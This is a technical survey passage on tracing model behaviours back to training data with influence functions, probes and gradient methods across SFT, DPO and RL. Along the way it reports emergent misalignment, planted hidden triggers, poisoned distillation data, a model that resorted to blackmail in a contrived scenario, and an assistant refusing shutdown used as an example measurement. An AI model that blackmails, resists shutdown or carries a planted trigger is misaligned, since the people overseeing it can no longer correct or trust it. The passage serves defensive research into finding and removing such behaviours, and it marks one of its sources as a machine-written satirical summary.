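LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2024, became the standard gradient method for selecting SFT data. The user supplies a few examples of a target task, and LESS looks for the training examples most likely to help with it:

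1. Train a LoRA adapter on a small random part of the dataset (5% in the original work) and save a checkpoint after each epoch. This warm-up moves B away from zero and collects the statistics that the optimiser needs.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every training example and convert it into the step that the Adam optimiser would take, so that parameters with habitually large gradients do not dominate.
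3. Project these steps, and the plain gradients of the target examples, to a few thousand numbers each.
4. Score each training example z by Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(qᵢ, sᵢ(z)), where qᵢ is the projected target gradient at checkpoint i, sᵢ(z) is the projected Adam step and ηᵢ is the average learning rate in that epoch.
5. Fine-tune on the examples with the highest scores.

The score is a version of TracIn and doesn't use a Hessian. It uses cosine similarity because short responses tend to have large gradients and would otherwise fill the top of the ranking. As with TrackStar, normalizing the gradients means that the score no longer estimates the size of an effect.

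Xia and colleagues reported that training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected often beat training on the full dataset. The method has since become a common baseline, and later work has adapted it to preference pairs.

### Own answers as queries

LESS uses reference answers as its targets. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the ASTRA team) argue that these make poor targets. A reference solution may use a style of reasoning that the model would never use, which gives it a high loss and a large gradient that partly reflects the style. DRIFT instead samples the model's own answers to the validation questions, weighting correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1.

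The weights matter more than they might seem to. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability c. Averaged over its own answers, the weighted gradient of the log-probability is

E[w ∇log p(y | x)] = ∇(c − (1 − c)) = 2∇c.

The measurement is therefore the model's accuracy on the question, rather than the probability of one text. If every answer had a weight of +1, the average would be zero, because it would be the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1.

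Wang and colleagues cite this zero as a reason to use the model's own answers, arguing that a query that barely moves the parameters respects the local nature of influence estimates. This is not a strong argument, because the counterfactual changes the weight of a training example, not of the query, and a query gradient of zero would give every training example a score of zero. When their control experiment gave wrong answers positive weights too, the first model in the table below scored 38.86%, almost exactly the same as with random selection.

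The experiments continued training two 7-billion-parameter models that had already finished SFT, each on a selected 10% of its original data. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Selection method | OLMo-3-7B | OpenR1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.17% | 57.23% |
| Random | 38.88% | 57.40% |
| Word matching | 39.59% | 57.32% |
| LESS | 37.43% | 57.28% |
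| Gradient dot product with reference answers | 38.73% | 57.85% |
| DRIFT | 40.12% | 58.66% |

DRIFT did best on both models, but it improved on no further training by only 0.95 and 1.43 points. Training directly on the sampled answers did much worse and cut the reasoning model's average to 49.33%.

Part of DRIFT's gain comes from a different correction for gradient length. Wang and colleagues found that the size of a raw score grows as the gradient's length raised to a power β, which varies by task. Cosine similarity divides by the length itself, which assumes that β is 1. They instead estimate β from the data and divide by the length raised to that power. One faulty training example, with a long prompt and the response "[To be determined following the aforementioned steps]", ranked in the top 0.004% without correction, the top 1.7% with cosine similarity, and about the top 25% with the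 fitted correction. The fitted correction beat cosine similarity by only 0.14 points in average accuracy.

The same kind of query would suit the shutdown refusal. One could sample many answers from the finished assistant, weighting each refusal +1 and each consent −1. The scores would then estimate how training examples affect how often the assistant refuses, regardless of its wording.

### An internal direction as the query

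Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, go a step further and drop the answer's probability from the measurement. Their method uses a direction v in the activations of one layer that stands for a trait, such as sycophancy. The measurement is how far the activations a on a query x_q point in that direction:

f(θ) = vᵀ a(x_q, θ)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. Ordinary queries contain many words unrelated to the trait, so training examples that share only those words may get high influence scores. The change is meant to avoid this.

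#### From influence to a probe

A much simpler score multiplies v by the activations on a training example and never computes a parameter gradient. Kowal and colleagues derive scores of this kind from Concept Influence. Let J_q and J_z be the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, on the query and on the training example z. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The chain rule gives

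∇f = J_qᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J_zᵀ g.

The second equation holds for parameters before the chosen layer. Later parameters cannot change f, so they drop out of the plain dot product. With the report's usual sign, the influence is

−vᵀ J_q (G + λI)⁻¹ J_zᵀ g.

Three simplifications turn this into a probe:

1. Replacing the inverse curvature with the identity matrix leaves −vᵀ M g, where M = J_q J_zᵀ. The matrix M describes how a parameter update that changes the activations on z carries over to the query.
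2. Replacing M with the identity as well leaves −vᵀ g. The vector −g is the direction in which the activations on z would have to move to lower the loss fastest, so the score is high if that direction agrees with v. If v = (1, 0) and g = (−0.3, 0.4), the score is 0.3.
3. Replacing −g with a difference in activations gives vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], where y is the training response and y′ is the model's own response to the same prompt. This is the projection difference, a score from earlier work on directions for character traits. Leaving out the second activation gives the vector filter, vᵀ a(x, y).

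The scores are "first-order" in that they ignore curvature, and the remaining error is not necessarily small. Setting M to the identity assumes that every change carries over fully from one text to another, and −g may not point in the same direction as the difference in activations. A further weakness of the vector filter is that it gives a high score to a response that shows the trait even if the model would have written the same thing anyway.

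Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* also builds on trait directions and checks its rankings by editing the dataset and retraining.

### Tests on emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a hard test for attribution because the training examples may look nothing like the bad answers.

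Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: biased political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. In one mathematics example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the response doubles 48 instead of halving it.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture for one epoch with LoRA. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They used the answers that showed each trait most strongly as queries. They compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions, the projection difference and the vector filter. Both gradient methods applied EK-FAC mostly to the attention layers, which Grosse and colleagues had left out.

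#### Removing and keeping the top examples

For each ranking, they retrained the model without the highest-scoring examples and, separately, on those examples alone. Removing the examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting, and training on them alone raised it. Training on the top 10% to 20% of a dataset could give a more "evil" model than training on all of it. In Qwen, training on the full insecure-code mixture produced an evil score of only about 1, while training on the selected subset produced one roughly ten times as high.

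Concept Influence separated good from bad examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and for both traits. The probes were less consistent. For the evil trait, they beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice data, but the vector filter sometimes failed entirely on the mathematics data. A wrong sum does not score as evil on a probe, although training on many wrong sums can make a model evil. The projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on opinions and medical advice.

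The probes need far less computation. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 with the projection difference, compared with 1,161 for influence functions and 1,170 for Concept Influence. The last two figures exclude the time to fit EK-FAC.

#### Grouping examples by feature

Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what the top examples had in common. This network breaks activations into many features, each active on only a few texts. They sorted the training data by feature and added up the influence for each one. For one query, a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the features ranked highly by ordinary influence functions included legal terms, tax relief and food, while those ranked highly by Concept Influence included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

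They add that the top feature under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher. That ratio means little because one method measures an activation and the other measures a loss. The retraining result is better evidence. Removing whole features changed the evil score more when Concept Influence had chosen them.

The direction v can also come from features that appear during fine-tuning, without anyone naming a trait first. In a toy experiment on a 33-million-parameter story model, Kowal and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made the model produce hostile text. They compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and used the new ones as directions. Ranking examples this way identified the planted ones with an average precision of up to 0.946, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

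#### An ordinary dataset

The synthetic mixtures are unusually easy in one respect, because half of each dataset is bad. Kowal and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on English conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection that is 2% to 3% toxic. Training on all the conversations raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest kept the instruction-following score at 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

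The method that used the least compute did best here, but the evil scores spanned less than two points out of 100. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small subsets, though the difference was within the error bars, and better on subsets above 10%.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Removing high-scoring examples worked on the misalignment datasets, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports much less favourable results. It studies abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise, and measures the average log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 such questions.

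Experiments on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters used EK-FAC scores to rank the SFT data, then changed 2.5% of it, taken from either the top (supposedly helpful examples) or the bottom (supposedly harmful ones). One supposedly helpful example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined to give it. A supposedly harmful one asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response speculated.

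There were three interventions:

- Deletion removed the selected examples.
- Upweighting doubled their weight in the loss.
- Rewriting kept the prompts but replaced the responses, either with varied ways of abstaining or with responses that encouraged answering.

Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order. Matched runs applied the same interventions to random examples. The outcome, tracked throughout training, was the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

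Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects that did not reliably beat the baseline and sometimes went in the wrong direction. When other weights were tried, the size of the effect had no consistent relation to the size of the change. This is a serious result for influence functions because they are supposed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight.

Rewriting the responses to abstain made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to do the opposite made the models abstain less. Both effects were much larger than when random examples were rewritten in the same way. Rewriting the examples ranked as helpful often caused a large early change that gradually faded, whereas the effect of rewriting those ranked as harmful could build up slowly and still be growing late in training. Gemma3-4B was an exception, as rewriting its harmful examples did not produce the largest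 final change. Rewriting and reweighting differed in broadly the same way for refusals on safety grounds.

#### Why the interventions differ

Let I(x, y) be the estimated effect of adding one copy of a prompt and response. To first order, the three interventions have different predicted effects:

| Intervention | Predicted change in the measurement |
|---|---|
| Delete the example | −I(x, y) |
| Double its weight | +I(x, y) |
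| Replace y with ỹ | I(x, ỹ) − I(x, y) |

Suppose I(x, y) is 0.001 because the model already predicts the response well, while an unexpected abstaining response to the same prompt would have an influence of 0.02. Deleting or doubling the example changes the measurement by 0.001, and replacing its response with the abstaining one changes it by 0.019. The original score gives only the first number.

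Influence can still help find good prompts for rewriting. In the simplified score −vᵀ M g, M depends largely on the contexts of the two texts, and g depends on the response. A score far from zero in either direction suggests that an update on the training example carries over to the query. Rewriting the response keeps M roughly the same but changes g, which would explain why both ends of the ranking were useful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports that selecting prompts for rewriting by influence worked better than other selection methods.

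Similar examples in the other 97.5% of the data can also make up for the deleted ones. The misalignment experiments left fewer substitutes because they removed or isolated much of the data behind a trait that the base model barely had. The scores are also local to one finished model, while these interventions changed hundreds or thousands of updates from the start of SFT. The rewriting result therefore supports using influence to choose where to intervene, but it is not evidence that influence accurately predicts the effects of reweighting.

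### Traits passed on by distillation

Developers often train one model, the student, on the responses of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and the student can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits along with its abilities. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* reproduces this with open models, for example by training a student on responses from a Gemma model that often expresses negative emotion. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) reports that traits can pass to the student even after filtering removes the training documents that obviously show them.

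A theorem in *Subliminal Learning* helps explain how. One small enough gradient step on any teacher output, on any topic, moves the student towards the teacher. To see roughly why, suppose that teacher and student began as the same model and that the teacher's parameters have since moved by a small amount δ. On a prompt x with Gauss-Newton Hessian Gₓ, the student's average step on the teacher's responses points along Gₓδ. The dot product of Gₓδ with δ is δᵀGₓδ, which is never negative.

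Each response can therefore carry a trace of the trait without mentioning it. If 4,000 responses together raised a log-probability by 4 and contributed equally, each would add 0.001, and reading the top ten would reveal nothing. However, *Subliminal Learning* found that this kind of transfer failed between models with different bases, so such transfer cannot explain every inherited trait.

Dropping suspicious prompts may also be the wrong remedy. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examines a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT, which was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's responses removed both traits, while dropping the prompts did not. Rewriting and deletion differed in the same way for abstention.

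Rosser and colleagues studied the problem in Phantom Transfer, a controlled setting that provides poisoned and clean versions of a teacher's dataset. Their method, GradDiff, is meant to identify the trait from gradients without being given a description of it. The details that follow come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a machine-written satirical summary, and need checking against the study.

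By that account, the teacher model had been made to favor Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and then answered ordinary prompts. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, and there were 4,000 poisoned responses, each paired with a clean one. GradDiff recovered four themes: US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. Each matches one of the four subjects, though "British spelling" is a clue to the trait rather than the trait itself. A rival method based on activations produced labels less clearly related to the subjects.

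Barlark also gives results for replacing 1% of the poisoned responses with their clean twins. The student's rate of mentioning the subject fell from 63% to 31% when a new method, SwapMagic, chose the replacements, to 37% with MAGIC, to 54% with a language model as judge and to 61% with random choice. If the figures are right, about 40 responses accounted for half of the effect, so the effect was much less evenly spread across responses than in the example above.

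Replacing responses generally worked better than deleting them, but replacing randomly chosen ones also helped, so some of the benefit came from adding clean data. The methods were also slow and needed a lot of compute. The setting was unrealistically favourable, because in practice a developer would seldom have a clean version of every response.

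## Influence in preference training and reinforcement learning

In SFT, each training example's gradient comes from a single response. In preference training, it comes from the contrast between two responses. RL weights each rollout's gradient according to its reward.

### The gradient of a preference pair

Let x be a prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score r. The usual loss is

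L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. An RL algorithm then trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

DPO trains the language model π on the pairs directly. It compares π with a frozen reference copy π_ref, normally the SFT checkpoint, and computes a margin:

m = β [log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]

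The margin is positive if training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. β is a positive constant, often 0.1. The loss is −log σ(m), and its gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

This vector replaces ∇L(z) in the influence formula. For a reward model, the bracket contains the gradients of the two reward scores, m is the difference between the scores, and there is no β.

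Because of the bracket, the model learns only from the difference between the two responses in a pair. If both responses refuse to be shut down and the chosen one is more polite, the gradients for refusing largely cancel. The pair may then have little influence on whether the assistant refuses shutdown, even though a text search for such refusals would rank it highly.

The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start of DPO, when the model and the reference are identical, and falls to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Pairs that the model has learned well therefore get low scores at the final checkpoint, like well-learned texts in pretraining. Because the loss is convex in m, m can be treated as the network's output, and the Gauss-Newton Hessian becomes the average of σ(m)σ(−m)∇m∇mᵀ.

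The formula also predicts how deleting a pair differs from swapping its labels. Let s be the influence the pair would have without the factor σ(−m). Deleting the pair changes the measurement by −σ(−m)s. Swapping the labels deletes the pair and adds the reversed pair, whose influence is −σ(m)s. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) sum to 1, the total change from a swap is −s, however well the model has learned the pair. The predicted effect of swapping is twice that of deletion at a margin of 0 and 21 times that of deletion at a margin of 3.

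### Trustworthiness before and after preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used these losses in *More RLHF, More Trust?* to study how preference training changed four open models: three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The data were about 100,000 response pairs from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

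They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses. They then ran DPO and, separately, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) from that checkpoint. PPO is an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model, and its rewards came from a public reward model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives average changes relative to the original models.

| Measure | Average change | Stage with the largest effect |
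|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotyped statements | +150% | SFT |
| Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | −25% | SFT |
| Leaks of private details given in the prompt | +12% | PPO or DPO |
| Failures to recognise a wrong action as wrong | −31% | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity of the worst of five responses | No clear change | – |

Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and then fell. Li and colleagues explain this by whether the loss uses one response or two. SFT imitates the chosen responses, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO use the contrast with the rejected responses, which are usually worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen responses had an average toxicity of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18.

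#### Scoring each stage

To trace the changes back to training data, they used DataInf, the fast approximation to the inverse Hessian that had given erratic results in the 2024 tests on Llama 2 and Mistral. DataInf suits models with few trainable parameters, so they compressed each layer's total change during fine-tuning into a LoRA adapter of rank 4. They used each stage's own loss. Each query was also a pair, consisting of a model's responses from before and after the stage.

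Because PPO has no fixed set of responses to score, Li and colleagues computed influence on the reward model instead. Their PPO scores therefore estimate how a preference pair affects the reward model's ranking of the earlier and later responses, but not how that effect carries through the RL updates to the language model.

Li and colleagues summarised each stage by dividing the average score of its training examples by the largest absolute score. They chose the sign so that a positive value indicates that the examples, on average, contributed to the observed change. For stereotyping in Llama-7B, the values were 0.115 for SFT, 0.044 for PPO and 0.027 for DPO. The higher value for SFT fits the finding that SFT caused most of the change, and Li and colleagues treat such matches as cross-validation.

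The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because dividing by the largest score removes the size of the effect. If 1,000 examples each have an influence of 0.001, the total and the summary score are both 1. If one of them had an influence of 1 instead, the total would roughly double, but the summary score would fall to 0.002. The summary score mostly measures how evenly influence is spread across examples, so comparing it between stages does not show which stage had the larger effect.

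They also picked out conversations that looked harmful for each measure and found that the scores mostly agreed with their judgement. They do not report retraining the models without the high-scoring pairs. The benchmark results show that the stages changed the models, but it remains a hypothesis that particular pairs explain the changes.

### A harmful behaviour that appeared during DPO

Goodfire, an interpretability company, did retrain the model in its study of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after DPO. The SFT checkpoint refused certain harmful requests that came with an ordinary instruction about the form of the answer, while the DPO checkpoint often complied. Both refused the same requests without that instruction. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test than a deliberately poisoned dataset.

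The DPO data contained 378,000 pairs. Goodfire ranked them in three ways:

- The probe is a direction in the SFT checkpoint's activations. For each of 150 prompts, the researchers subtracted the activations on the SFT checkpoint's refusal from those on the DPO checkpoint's compliant answer, then averaged the differences. They scored each training pair by the cosine between this direction and the difference in activations between its chosen and rejected responses.
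- The gradient method is LESS with gradients of the DPO loss. The target examples were the same 150 prompts, with a harmful response as the chosen one and a harmless response as the rejected one.
- The language-model judge was GPT-5-mini, which rated the toxicity of both responses. The score is the difference between the two ratings.

For each ranking, the researchers removed the top pairs, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and sampled 100 responses to each of 120 held-out prompts. Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. The probe beat the gradient method and the judge at that size, but both did better than the probe at the smallest removal size.

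| Ranking method | Cost of ranking all pairs |
|---|---|
| Probe | 12 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| Gradient method | 128 GPU-hours, about $320 |
| Language-model judge | About $500 in fees |

The probe's price excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts. Goodfire started with 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 responses to each from each of the two checkpoints, both with and without the extra instruction. GPT-5-mini therefore had to rate 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as the judge rated to rank the whole dataset. Excluding this cost doesn't affect the probe's advantage over the gradient method, which used the same prompts, but it does affect the comparison with the judge, which didn't need them.

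In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78% and slightly lowered mathematics performance. Swapping reduced harmful responses more than deletion did, as the gradient predicts, but far less than twice as much. Deletion alone had removed most of the behaviour, and a linear estimate is unreliable when 30,000 pairs change.

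GPT-4o had produced the labels by grading responses from a pool of 20 models, with the highest-graded response becoming the chosen one. Goodfire identified four models in the pool whose chosen responses were especially common near the top of a ranking, and dropped every pair that included a response from any of them. Different rankings picked different sets of four, and the best of these several attempts reduced harmful responses by 84%.

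As in the grammar experiments, retraining tested groups of examples and not the score of any single pair.

### Why online reinforcement learning breaks the formula

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. In online RL, the model samples new rollouts as it trains, so the training data is not fixed and the influence formula does not apply directly.

The reward also changes what a gradient means. To a first approximation, the update for a rollout y is A∇log π(y|x), where the advantage A is positive if the reward was better than expected and negative if it was worse. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

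Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

#### A group of four rollouts

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao et al., 2025) shows that, for one small step, the influence of a group of answers like this on the model's performance is proportional to √(α(1 − α)), where α is the share of correct answers.

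| Rewards | Advantages | √(α(1 − α)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

This factor multiplies the difference between two averages, which are how much the measurement would rise if a correct rollout became more likely and how much it would rise if an incorrect one did. In the first row, for example, the measurement could be the log-probability of some other answer, and its gradient could have dot products of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 with the rollouts' gradients. The averages are then 0.2 for the correct rollouts and 0.1 for the incorrect ones, so the group's influence is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05 times the learning rate. The third rollout is incorrect, but its contribution is positive because making it less likely raises the measurement.

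If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update, although some recipes add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which can still produce one. When the model now answers a prompt correctly all four times, training on that prompt may still have changed the model a great deal earlier, when only one answer in four was correct and that answer got an advantage of +1.73. A score computed from fresh rollouts at the final checkpoint would give this prompt no reward-driven influence.

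Rollouts in a group also affect one another's weights. Deleting the one wrong answer from the second row makes the three remaining rewards equal, so the group's update disappears. A score that keeps the other advantages fixed would miss most of that effect.

### Attribution within one round

One way around these problems is to study a single round of training, during which the rollouts stay fixed. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for PPO by scoring each record in the round by the dot product between its gradient and that of a target, essentially applying TracIn to one round. In games and control tasks, a record is one action with its situation, reward and advantage. For a language model, it is a prompt with a complete response.

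The target can be the log-probability of an action. To measure performance, Hu and colleagues used the product of log π(a|s) and the advantage of action a in state s, averaged over the same records they were scoring, so the method needs no additional rollouts.

In a simple navigation game, they estimated the true advantages by repeatedly playing on from the same positions. The most harmful records tended to have advantages that were badly wrong, often with the wrong sign, meaning the critic had rated bad moves as good or good moves as bad. This gives a concrete reason for the low scores, whether or not filtering helps.

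They also tracked which records supported a particular action, such as slowing down behind another car. Early in training, the top records paired the action with a positive advantage, whatever the situation. Later, the top records came from similar situations. Near convergence, most scores were close to zero and the top records had no clear pattern, so an investigator who looked only at the end of training would see mostly noise.

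#### Faster training

Hu and colleagues used the scores to filter out harmful records before each update. In six games and control tasks, training with this filter matched the results of standard PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. When they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open language model, to write less toxic text, the filter discarded about half of the responses, and total running time fell to about a quarter.

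Dropping records at random did worse than standard training in the control tasks, so the scores contained useful information. But a filter can work even if its estimate of every individual effect is wrong, as long as the discarded records are worse on average than the rest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because the scores don't account for how an update changes later rollouts.

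### Following an update into later rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the missing counterfactual, in which one use of a rollout record is removed from one update and training continues with rollouts from the altered model. The influence of that use is the resulting change in the final model's performance.

To estimate it without rerunning, they extend the unrolling recursion. Let Δₜ be the rate at which the parameters after update t change as the record loses weight, and let Δ₀ be that rate when the model sampled the current round's rollouts. Then

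Δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Δₜ + BₜΔ₀.

The first term is the same as in supervised learning. The second is the sampling effect. Bₜ describes how changing the model that generated the rollouts would alter the average update. For example, if an update makes the model check its answers more often, later rounds contain more checked answers to learn from.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates on two simulated robots, retraining over two rounds with newly sampled rollouts. The table gives the LDS.

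| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Tracking later updates helped, but including the sampling effect made almost no difference. But the effect had little time to build up in two rounds. The paper proves a bound on its relative size over longer runs, assuming that the learning rate falls steadily. Liu and colleagues do not determine when the sampling effect might dominate.

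An LDS of about 0.2 on this direct test of the counterfactual is low, but the scores were still accurate enough to improve training. A filter based on the simpler version reduced GPT-Neo's toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter. In a simulated landing task, some records looked harmful over one round but were beneficial over several. This suggests that single-round scores can have the wrong sign when used to estimate a record's effect on the finished model.

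The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, although the experiments used Adam. The language-model experiment measured toxicity during training and did not compare individual scores with the effects of removal.

### Selecting rollouts and prompts for reasoning

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, apply a similar filter to reasoning. Their method, I-PPO, computes the gradient of the SFT loss on a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer. It scores each rollout by the dot product of this gradient with the rollout's PPO gradient, drops rollouts with negative scores, and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

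On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, I-PPO's exact-match accuracy was 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points higher than ordinary PPO's across five models. The gain in accuracy by majority vote over several answers was smaller, at 1.7 to 4.2 points.

Part of the gain may come from the worked solutions. Through the validation gradient, they give I-PPO information about good reasoning at every update, which the PPO baseline doesn't get during RL. A high score means that a rollout pushes the parameters in roughly the direction that imitating those solutions would. Shu and colleagues use this to detect flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. This is useful, but it is a different application from explaining where a behaviour came from.

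The weights also favour rollouts with large gradients. If two gradients point in the same direction and one is twice as long, the longer one gets twice the score and twice the weight, so it contributes four times as much to the update.

#### Reusing old rollouts

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores prompts instead of rollouts. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example from a program that checks mathematical answers. Scoring a prompt for the current model would normally require new rollouts, and in the paper's setting a rollout step took 320 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for the forward and backward pass.

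Their method, CROPI, therefore samples rollouts from the initial model once, before training. At later checkpoints, it reuses these rollouts and weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the initial one. It scores each prompt by the cosine similarity between the prompt's estimated gradient and the gradient of a validation set. At the start of each stage, it selects the 10% of prompts with the highest scores.

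With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, CROPI reached the same performance as training on all prompts in 2.66 times fewer steps. This comparison excludes the time spent on the initial rollouts and scoring. After 1,000 steps, average accuracy on the two target benchmarks was about 70.3%, compared with 69.4% for the full dataset and 69.3% for prompts selected by how often the model solved them.

The stored rollouts can give a misleading estimate of how a prompt would update the current model. If the initial model failed all its attempts, the stored advantages are zero, even if the current model succeeds half the time. If the initial model had mixed results and the current one always succeeds, the prompt can score highly although new rollouts would produce no update. Zhu and colleagues found that the stored rollouts approximate the current gradient "to a certain extent". The approximation is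 good enough to choose a useful tenth of the data, but the score is a poor measure of how an individual prompt affected training.

### A planted behaviour with a known cause

A direct test of attribution needs a behaviour whose cause is known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built such a test, along with a set of evaluation tools called BehaviorTrace. The behaviour was for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT".

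Training began with ten SFT examples, repeated over 200 steps, which introduced the association so that RL only had to strengthen it. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps, with four rollouts per prompt and 16 per step. During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the rollouts received a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

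Nautiyal ran the experiment with three random seeds. On 20 held-out prompts with the trigger, the final models produced QZXBT in 100%, 40% and 70% of cases.

To check the cause, Nautiyal used an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random had no effect with any seed. These runs predate the study's checks that training had started afresh and finished properly, so their results are slightly less reliable than the main ones.

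#### Gradient size alone

The first test gave every rollout in a step the same gradient and ranked all the rollouts from training. Precision is the share of the top n rollouts that were boosted, where n is the total number of boosted rollouts. One control ranked rollouts by gradient size, regardless of the behaviour.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the behaviour's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
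| TRAK-style estimate | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn over checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient size alone reached a precision of 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. Without this control, a precision of four times chance would have looked like successful attribution.

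GRPO's normalisation explains why. If all four rollouts contain QZXBT and are otherwise equally good, but only two receive the bonus, the rewards differ by 8 and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the bonus there would be no update. The bonus therefore creates large gradients in the steps where it applies. In this example the gradients have no consistent direction, because the update makes two uses of QZXBT more likely and two less likely.

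The targeted methods identified the period when the bonus applied, but not the rollouts that received it. Between 43% and 47% of rollouts from the first 200 steps received the bonus, so picking at random from that period would have beaten every method in the table. Among those rollouts, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. The 16 rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so the methods could at best rank steps, and even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance.

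#### Separate gradients for each rollout

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout at step 100, using new rollouts from the saved checkpoint because the training logs did not include the original text. The test measured how often a method ranked a rollout containing QZXBT above one from the same group without it, where chance is 0.5. This shows whether gradients can detect the behaviour, but not which rollouts caused it, since the model never trained on the new ones.

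By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so responses without it were unusual for the model. Ranking responses by fluency, the average log-probability of their tokens, did at least as well as every gradient method in the same sample. For seed 2, the fluency ranking scored 0.724, compared with 0.669 for the best directional method.

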